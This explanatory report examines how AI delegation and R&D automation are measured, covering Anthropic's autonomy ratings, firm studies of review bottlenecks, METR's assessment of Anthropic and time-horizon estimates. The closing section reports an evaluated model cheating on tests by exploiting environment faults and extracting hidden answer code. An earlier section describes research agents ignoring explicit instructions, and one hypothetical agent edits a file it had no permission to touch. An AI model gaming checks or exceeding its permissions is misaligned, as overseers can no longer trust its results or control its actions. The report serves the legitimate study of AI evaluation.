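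Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model may misjudge the records in a consistent direction, for instance by taking "Claude fixed it" literally when an engineer had spent an hour correcting the fix. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

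The low figure for February is some evidence that the model does not greatly overstate autonomy. If Anthropic rated both months the same way, and much of the work in February was already at AL3, a model that often mistook AL3 for AL4 should have produced a February figure above 1 percent. This argument is weaker if the records changed. As people get used to agents, they may stop mentioning small corrections in Slack, and the model would rate the same division of labour as more autonomous. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of records from both months without seeing the model's ratings.

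### Where "0 to 20 percent" comes from

The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report* (2026) reports that developers use AI in roughly 60 percent of their work but can "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their tasks. These figures come from the company's 2025 study of its own staff, which the foreword links to and credits to Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. The "developers" are the 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers who answered the study's August 2025 survey.

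Question 20 of Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff to estimate "what percentage of your work you could currently fully delegate to Claude". The options were 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 and 80–100 percent, and more than half chose the first. The "0 to 20 percent" figure is therefore the lowest of five answer options. It reflects staff's own estimates, not measurements, and excludes those who chose a higher option, who could have been nearly half of respondents.

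The survey asked about "your work" and Claude, but the trends report refers to "tasks" and AI. The survey also asked what people could delegate, which may be more than they do delegate, since someone might trust Claude with a refactor and still prefer to do it herself. It didn't define "fully delegate". Anthropic notes that some respondents may have taken the phrase to mean work that needs no verification, and others work that needs only light oversight. Under the first interpretation, a task that a person checks before merging wouldn't count as fully delegated.

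The 60 percent and "0 to 20" figures are also different kinds of statistic. The 60 percent is an average, 59 percent before rounding, of answers to a separate question about how much work involves Claude, while "0 to 20" is the band that most people chose. If just over half the staff picked the lowest band and everyone else picked 20–40, the average share that people could delegate would be about 20 percent, counting each band at its midpoint. If everyone else picked 80–100, it would be about 49 percent. The second case is far-fetched, but the published result doesn't rule it out. Averages for both questions would have made a fairer comparison.

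The sample has weaknesses too. Sixty-eight responses came from people who saw the survey in Slack channels, and the other 64 came from the 207 people the researchers contacted directly. The first question asked for the respondent's name, and Anthropic warns that employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits as a result. For this question, that bias would make the low answer more believable, because people with a reason to praise Claude still said they could hand over little of their work.

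The larger problem is that the figure is old. The most capable models Anthropic's staff could use at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the company says almost none of its research and development was at AL4 even six months later. The trends report doesn't date the result, so a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about 2026.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a repeat of the question. In March 2026, it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with AI, not how much they could delegate. The closest later question is in a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 and used in its June Economic Index report. The company asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and analysed about 9,700 responses.

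The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that about 33 percent of users said AI could handle 30 to 60 percent of their tasks, 14 percent said 60 to 90 percent, and around 4 percent thought Claude could do their whole job. The "half of Claude users" in the headline is the sum of these three groups. But someone in the first group might mean 35 percent, so the answers show only that about 18 percent of users put the share above 60 percent.

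This result and the 2025 one don't show that delegation has grown, because the two surveys aren't comparable. Only about 30 percent of the later respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, the bands were different, and "entirely on its own" may be stricter or looser than "fully delegate". Anthropic also found that people's estimates of what AI could do were consistently higher than the share of tasks in their occupations that it had seen people do with Claude. Anthropic suggests this is partly because not everyone in an occupation does every task, and because the survey reached heavier users of AI.

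Repeating the original survey would be cheap and unusually informative. The questionnaire also asked staff how much of their work they expected to be able to fully delegate twelve months later, in August 2026. Asking the same people again would show how their answers had changed and how accurate their predictions were. It would also show whether people whose company reports 26 percent at AL4 agree that they can hand over that much.

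### What a better measure would count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for AI companies, several of which would suit any software team. It argues that no single measure tracks automation well, so companies should use several with different weaknesses. Three of the measures are directly relevant to delegation.

The first is to use software that automatically records how people divide their time. For the invented team, this would show how many hours developers spend writing instructions for the 30 delegated tasks and checking the results. Five hours would mean that agents have taken over most of a 30-hour job, while 25 would mean that the developers have mostly exchanged one kind of work for another. A count of tasks would not show this difference. The difficulty is privacy, since few people want software to log their working day, and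 a developer who suspects that her manager will judge her by the log may change how she works.

The second measure is a list of the actions that agents may take at each level of human approval, including none. A company could compile one from its existing rules and update it regularly. Chan and colleagues rank this among the most feasible measures of how automation affects oversight. The list records only what is permitted, so it can't show how often agents use those permissions or whether a required review lasts two minutes. But it is harder to misread than a percentage. An outsider learns more about delegation from "Agents may merge documentation but not database changes without approval" than from "AI writes 80 percent of our code".

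The third proposed measure is the proportion of AI-generated work that is defective, broken down by how much oversight the work received. This would connect the amount of delegation to its consequences, but it takes the most effort of the proposals because the company has to label each change when it is made and trace faults back to it later. Teams usually give risky changes more review, so the most closely reviewed work may have the most defects even if review helps. The company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing some low-risk changes for full review and comparing them with similar changes that skipped it.

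*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". For sensitive measures, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. Anthropic wants other AI companies to publish figures comparable to its own, but comparisons will mean little until the companies agree on a unit. For identical work, a company that counts tasks could report 30 percent while one that counts hours reports 7.5 percent.

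For an ordinary software team, a useful minimum would be to measure the delegated share of each task type both by number of tasks and by the hours those tasks would take by hand. The hours are hard to estimate once nobody does the work by hand, so the team could use typical times from before it had agents. Keeping those times fixed would prevent revised estimates from changing the share.

The team should also list separately the work that it would not have done without agents. Suppose the invented team's agents add 100 tiny fixes next month, each of which would take a developer fifteen minutes by hand. Agents now complete 130 of 200 tasks. The share of delegated tasks rises from 30 to 65 percent and the share of hours from 7.5 to about 13 percent, but the developers still have the same 70 tasks to do or direct.

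## Does delegation raise output once review is counted?

The large studies of 2026 agree that coding agents make teams write much more code. The effect on finished software is far smaller, and one of the studies could not detect it. A bottleneck in review seems to explain much of the difference. Most of the studies record when people started using a tool but not how closely they steered it, so their results usually combine assisted and delegated work.

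### When only drafting gets faster

Suppose the online shop has five developers who work a combined 200 hours a week. They spend 120 hours drafting changes, set aside up to 60 for reviewing them, and spend the rest in meetings. Each draft takes six hours and each review takes two. The developers could review 30 changes a week but draft only 20, so they finish 20.

An agent then makes drafting four times faster. In the same 120 hours, the developers draft 80 changes but can still review only 30. Output rises by only 50 percent, and the review queue grows by 50 changes every week. After four weeks, 200 changes are waiting, which would take nearly seven weeks to review.

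Waiting times grow well before review is full. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random and take varying times to review, and the average time a change spends waiting and under review is

1 / (reviews possible per week − changes arriving per week)

If reviewers can handle 30 changes a week and 20 arrive, the wait is a tenth of a week, or half a working day. At 27 arrivals it is a third of a week, and at 29 it is a whole week. A manager who sees reviewers keeping up at 27 may not expect two more changes a week to triple the wait.

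What the shop gains in the end depends on how it handles review.

| Arrangement once drafting is four times faster | Changes finished per week |
|---|---|
| 60 hours for review, two hours per change | 30 |
| 60 hours for review, three hours per change because the code is less familiar | 20 |
| Developers divide 180 hours between drafting and review as needed, two hours per review | 51 |
| The same, with three hours per review | 40 |
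| 60 hours for review, two hours per change, and half the changes merge without a human reviewer | 60 |

In the second row, the shop's output is the same as at the start, although its developers draft four times as fast. Output is higher in the third row because the developers use the time they save on drafting to review. The last row looks better still, but 30 changes a week reach the shared code without a second person reading them.

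Full delegation doesn't necessarily help. If a developer spends only 15 minutes writing an instruction and the agent does the rest, the first row is still 30. She gains only if she spends the freed time on reviews, which raises the third row from 51 to 80.

### More code at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this effect in about 300 million work records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records include code, task lists and calendars, and come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the two economists could compare each firm's change after adoption with the change at firms that had not adopted yet or never did. The comparison assumes that all the firms would have changed in similar ways without the tools.

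The first column below covers assistants, which suggest code as a developer types or answer her questions in a chat, so it concerns assisted work. The second column covers agents and probably mixes assisted and delegated work.

| Effect of the firm's adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
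| Tasks and projects completed | Small rise (could be chance) | Small rise (could be chance) |

For the last row, Chen and Stratton counted entries in Jira, a program many companies use to track tasks. A task counts as resolved once its code is in use, so this measure comes after review. The data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent in resolved tasks from agents. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This roughly matches the second row of the shop's table, where more drafts arrive and each one takes more work to review.

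A count of tasks could miss a gain if agents led teams to take on bigger tasks. To test this, the economists trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. Their measure could still miss small repairs that nobody enters in Jira, which are the sort of work that agents make worth doing. The 12 percent limit is therefore better evidence about planned work than about a team's total output.

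The estimates are also for whole firms rather than individual users. A firm counts as an adopter even if a third of its engineers ignore the tool, which lowers the average effect. Firms also don't seem to have used the gain to cut staff. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, and could rule out a fall in total staff of more than 2.9 percent.

### One company that doubled its pull requests

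In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. By the end of the period, it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI, but the label doesn't show whether a developer steered the agent, so this study too covers both steered and unsteered work.

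Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To account for this, He et al. compared each developer with her own earlier months and with colleagues in the same calendar month, and found a 1.46-fold increase. Only about 12 percent of that increase came when a developer first used AI. The rest built up as she used it more, reaching about a twofold increase after nine months.

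The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The tools were not assigned at random, and two other statistical methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

Developers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The growth was largest in fixes, at 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for features. Without the company's task list, the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

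The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. People commented on more pull requests than before, but they didn't keep up with the growth, and the company let automation cover the difference.

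The share of pull requests that merged stayed roughly level, as did the share that reverted an earlier change. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weak evidence for anything more, because a merge is a less reliable sign of quality when a machine does the reviewing, and reverts undercount defects here as they did in Vercel's trial. Developers who opened AI-written pull requests were at least no more likely to follow them with a fix than with a new feature.

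Those pull requests also took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge, after adjustment for size, author and month. They received about 9 percent more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have been working harder to understand the code, which matches the three-hour reviews in the shop example.

Adopting AI also raised output more in newer repositories. The increase was 44 percent in those created since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, where it could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Either way, a company whose software is mostly fifteen years old should expect a smaller gain than the headline figure.

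Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which works out at roughly $19 per pull request. That is still much less than an hour of a developer's time costs, and the hours of review probably cost more than the tokens.

### Do the gains last?

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), made a similar comparison using open-source projects that had adopted Cursor. Projects sped up for a short time, but their code stayed more complex afterwards. Cursor is an editor in which people usually work alongside the AI, so this is mostly evidence about assisted work. If complex code slows later changes, a team could have a good first quarter and then work more slowly over the following year.

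The gain at the software company didn't fade in the same way and was still growing after nine months. Its developers had newer models, and the company was reorganising itself around the tools. But He and colleagues measured pull requests, merges and reverts there, not code complexity, so the company's figures can't rule out the slower kind of damage found in the Cursor projects.

Less thorough review is one way such damage could build up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account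 for much of it.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those without traces of AI. A team that only compared how often agents' and people's work was reviewed could miss this, because both may be getting less attention than before. Fewer comments might mean cleaner code, but tired reviewers are at least as likely an explanation, since the amount of code was growing quickly.

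### From commits to releases

The shop's customers benefit from a change only when it reaches them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gain from AI tools up to that point, using records of AI use from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched developers who used AI tools with similar developers who didn't, and compared the two groups before and after adoption. Unlike most such studies, theirs separates three generations of tools.

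| Tools in use | Increase in commits | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% | Assisted |
| Interactive agents added | 140% | Mostly assisted |
| Autonomous agents added | 180% | Includes delegated tasks |

The increases are cumulative, so autonomous agents take a developer from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original number of commits. That is about 17 percent more than she produced with the earlier tools, while interactive agents had added 71 percent to what she produced with autocomplete. Most of the rise in commits came with tools that a person directs, although autonomous agents were the newest, and people may not have learned to use them well.

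Much of that rise in code never reached users. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (June 2026) reports that lines of code rose 741 percent, while pull requests rose 65 percent and releases 20 percent. MIT Sloan's September article on work by its economist Mert Demirer gives increases of 50 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases. The two figures for releases may come from different versions of the paper, but either is a small fraction of the growth in code.

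Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a team could put twice as many improvements in each one without changing the count. The economists therefore also looked at four large app marketplaces, where they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. The marketplace data exclude software that companies write for themselves, but they make it harder to argue that useful products increased much more than the modest number of releases suggests.

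Their explanation is that AI can't easily replace the human steps that remain. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are needed in a fixed ratio, like wheels and frames for bicycles, and grows as one can more easily stand in for the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 for AI and human effort. A standard formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen here only for illustration, is

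output = (½ A⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A quadruples while H stays the same, output rises by 25 percent. If A grows without limit, output never rises by more than 26 percent. Different weights would move the ceiling, but with an elasticity this low there is always one, and the way past it is to raise H or need less of it.

The human effort in this formula includes review, testing, integration and deciding what to release. A company could hire reviewers and then find that its releases are delayed because someone still has to approve them. Demirer and colleagues' result therefore covers more than a review bottleneck, whereas Chen and Stratton's data suggest a bottleneck in review specifically.

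### Feeling faster and being faster

Developers are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 real tasks, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each one. According to Philipp Dubach's summary, they took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

The trial measured assisted work with tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do now. The developers also knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add. He and colleagues point out that the slowdown is consistent with the small gains in their company's older repositories. The trial's more lasting result is the 39-point gap between the perceived and measured effects on speed, since better models don't obviously make their users better at estimating.

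When METR returned to the question in a 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027 (METR, 2026). The March 2025 estimate looks back to about the same time as the trial, in which AI slowed people down. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the survey asked about value and a slower task can produce better work. But METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, which suggests that knowing about the gap between estimates and measured results makes people more careful.

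METR applied the same caution to Anthropic in May 2026, when it reviewed part of a risk report in which the company had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because few people had answered and partly because of how the questions were framed.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

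From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. To go beyond the earlier surveys, they interviewed about fifteen staff members and examined benchmark scores, computing records and figures on AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

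The main measure was an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

Benchmark progress isn't the same as software output, but it has an advantage over counts of code because a model scores better only if the whole process behind it has worked, including the experiments, the training and any review. Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so here too the final result grew much less than the volume of code.

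METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much merged code implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher achieves. That estimated gain is already much smaller than the increase in code, but the real gain may be smaller still, since the GitHub developers wrote 8.4 times as many lines and released only 20 to 30 percent more.

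METR estimated that AI was probably responsible for about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration, an estimate that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes as very uncertain. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

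Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

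The second reason matters even if everyone answered honestly. Suppose AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45 percent unchanged. The whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half as long as before. An employee who thinks mainly of the part that became faster will report a twelvefold gain, even though the job as a whole is only about twice as fast.

#### How far to trust the estimate

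Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. His safety concern is reasonable, and it is also convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

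The published numbers are not very stable either. Bot Mutiny reports that different choices in the analysis give results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier scores were understated, some of the apparent acceleration would be an artefact of that low starting point.

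METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. It adds that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. The researchers disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

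METR took no money from Anthropic, but it used free tokens from the company for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their contribution. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These potential conflicts of interest are a reason to wait for a second assessment before treating "twice as fast" as settled, though they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

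### Large gains without full autonomy

Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. The Indian Express notes that human researchers remain in control. If METR's estimate is about right, one of the heaviest users of AI agents roughly doubled its rate of progress while people still directed most of the work. This fits the company's index, which showed no work at AL5 in August.

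However, "fully autonomous" is a stricter standard than delegation. An agent that runs an experiment from one instruction and gives the result to a researcher has completed a delegated task, but METR's interviewees might well have called that assistance. The investigation therefore shows that large gains don't require removing people from the process, but it can't show how much of the gain came from steering agents closely and how much from handing them whole tasks.

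The balance could also shift soon. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" in fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. METR saw no clear obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident about this. A machine can score much of the research on model training, which makes that research a better candidate for autonomy than work on a shop's checkout page.

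An ordinary software team first needs to know whether drafting or review limits its output. With 60 hours a week for review and two hours per change, the online shop finishes 30 changes a week whether its developers steer the agent or let it work alone. If better tests and smaller changes cut each review to one hour, the shop finishes 60 changes a week without delegating more work.

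## How far do claims of autonomy exceed what has been shown to be safe?

Most published claims of autonomy describe what an agent can sometimes finish alone. Before a team stops checking a type of task, it needs to know how often the agent gets such tasks right and whether it stays within its permissions. Suppose an agent renames the online shop's tax function correctly on Monday but misses three files in a similar job on Tuesday. On Wednesday it completes the job correctly, but first overwrites a settings file it had no permission to edit. Monday's result supports the claim that the agent can rename functions autonomously, but Tuesday's missed files and Wednesday's unauthorized edit are good reasons to keep checking its work.

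In METR's tests, the tasks that one leading model completed 50% of the time were at least five times as long as those it completed 80% of the time. Skipping review often requires a success rate above 80%.

### Half the time, or four times in five

Many claims about agents' progress rely on METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

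1. METR collects over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark.
2. Skilled professionals attempt most of them, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
3. The agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
5. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon works the same way.

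Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours.

In May 2026, METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, were at least 16 hours at 50 percent and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent. The fitted curve also allows a rough estimate for stricter success rates. It has the form

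p / (1 − p) = (T / t)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, T is the 50 percent horizon, and k shows how quickly success falls off. At 80 percent the left side is 4. Taking T as exactly 16 hours gives 4 = (16 / 3.1)ᵏ, so k is about 0.85. The table uses this to estimate the other two horizons. It also shows what each success rate would mean for a team that delegates 50 such tasks a day, five days a week, with automatic checks that catch 90 percent of failures.

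| Success rate | Task length | Failures a day | Failures that pass the checks each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | At least 16 hours | 25 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 95% | About 29 minutes (extrapolated) | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 99% | About 4 minutes (extrapolated) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At an 80 percent success rate, the team should expect ten failures a day. If failures are independent, only about one day in 70,000 will have none. A failure that the checks catch only wastes time, so the decision to skip review depends as much on the checks as on the agent. In the earlier refactor example, skipping review was worthwhile as long as fewer than one change in thirty had a serious defect. If every failure is serious, the agent meets that standard only if the checks catch at least 86 percent of its failures. For the payment code, where the limit was one in 600, they would have to catch 99.3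 percent.

The bottom two rows of the table are much less certain than the others. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for them. If the same is true of a team's own work, splitting a half-hour task into three-minute pieces would hardly improve an AI's chance of succeeding at each one, though a person could check the pieces more easily.

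Failures are probably not independent either. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is encouraging for delegation by task type, because a team that identifies the tasks an agent always fails can stop delegating them. But if the team delegates 50 similar tasks on the same day, most of them could fail together.

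### Why the horizon may not apply to a team's own work

The people METR timed were skilled but new to each task, so a three-hour task is one that might take a new hire or freelancer three hours. Someone who knows the code may need far less time. In a November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the estimated difference at up to tenfold, which would reduce Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon to under 20 minutes for an insider. The tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judges the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

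METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As models complete nearly all the tasks, the results depend more on the analysis, as METR (2026) acknowledged after a correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon as four hours rather than 3 hours 6 minutes. A larger uncertainty comes from measuring how long the tasks take humans. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon anywhere from about 1 hour 20 minutes to 7 hours. The growth rate was much more stable, since no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent.

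METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, with results reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. An agent's record on tasks with automatic checks is therefore a poor guide to whether a team can trust it to choose those checks.

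### What agents finish on real work

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is less independence than the name suggests. The same post reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Any of these tasks that needed steering would fail VirtusLab's test of autonomy.

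An intervention might be a major correction or a short answer to a question, so the figure doesn't show how much help the agents needed. An AI classifier rated whether each task had succeeded, and the graphs left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the published success rates are too high.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rates also differ a good deal by type of work. The table combines three broad categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* with three narrower tasks from OpenAI's summary.

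| Work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

An agent that only watches a training run can't damage it directly, though it can miss a problem. Mistakes in code that serves users can do wider damage, and agents completed only a quarter of that work on their own. These figures support setting separate rules for each task type, but they don't show how much task type matters by itself, because the coding tasks may also have been longer.

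The rise since March is hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). If they stopped delegating tasks that agents often failed, the success rate would rise even with the same model. Researchers who trust a better model may also give it harder work, which could lower the rate.

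Naam used this kind of data to estimate 80 percent horizons for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that extend METR's chart to newer models give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. In a chart Naam cites, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, credits the most powerful models with autonomous tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

METR may have measured its own tasks correctly despite these estimates. In real work, even a short request can fail because it is ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool breaks, and such failures sharply lower the 80 percent horizon. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for these cases, so his 16 minutes depends partly on his own assumptions. Still, a team's requests will often be ambiguous too, so the lower figures are probably more useful for planning than the chart.

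Epoch AI tested six models on its own employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. Meeting an employer's standard is harder than passing a test, but it is what a manager means by work that needs no checking.

### Good engineering, rejected research

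In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work alone on the central questions of two papers. Researchers had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for running experiments, and full internet access. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

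The agents did all the engineering without human help. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

Some of the agents' mistakes would matter in software work too. The researchers had told them to get regular reviews from other AI tools. Those reviews found many of the faults that the human authors later raised, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and finished with hours and more than half of the money left. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. An agent with a good reviewer can therefore still produce poor work if it can't tell when to abandon its approach.

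The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same mistakes. They haven't yet reported results for newer models such as Claude Opus 5. Open-ended research is much harder to specify than a refactor, so a team can learn little from the rejections about its mechanical work. The rejections are more relevant to a vaguely specified feature, where the agent has to decide what counts as a good result.

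### When an agent cheats on the check

Relying on an automatic check means assuming that the agent tried to do the task. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that this assumption can fail. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

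METR found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same standard agent software. Sol's estimated 50 percent time horizon depended almost completely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
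| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

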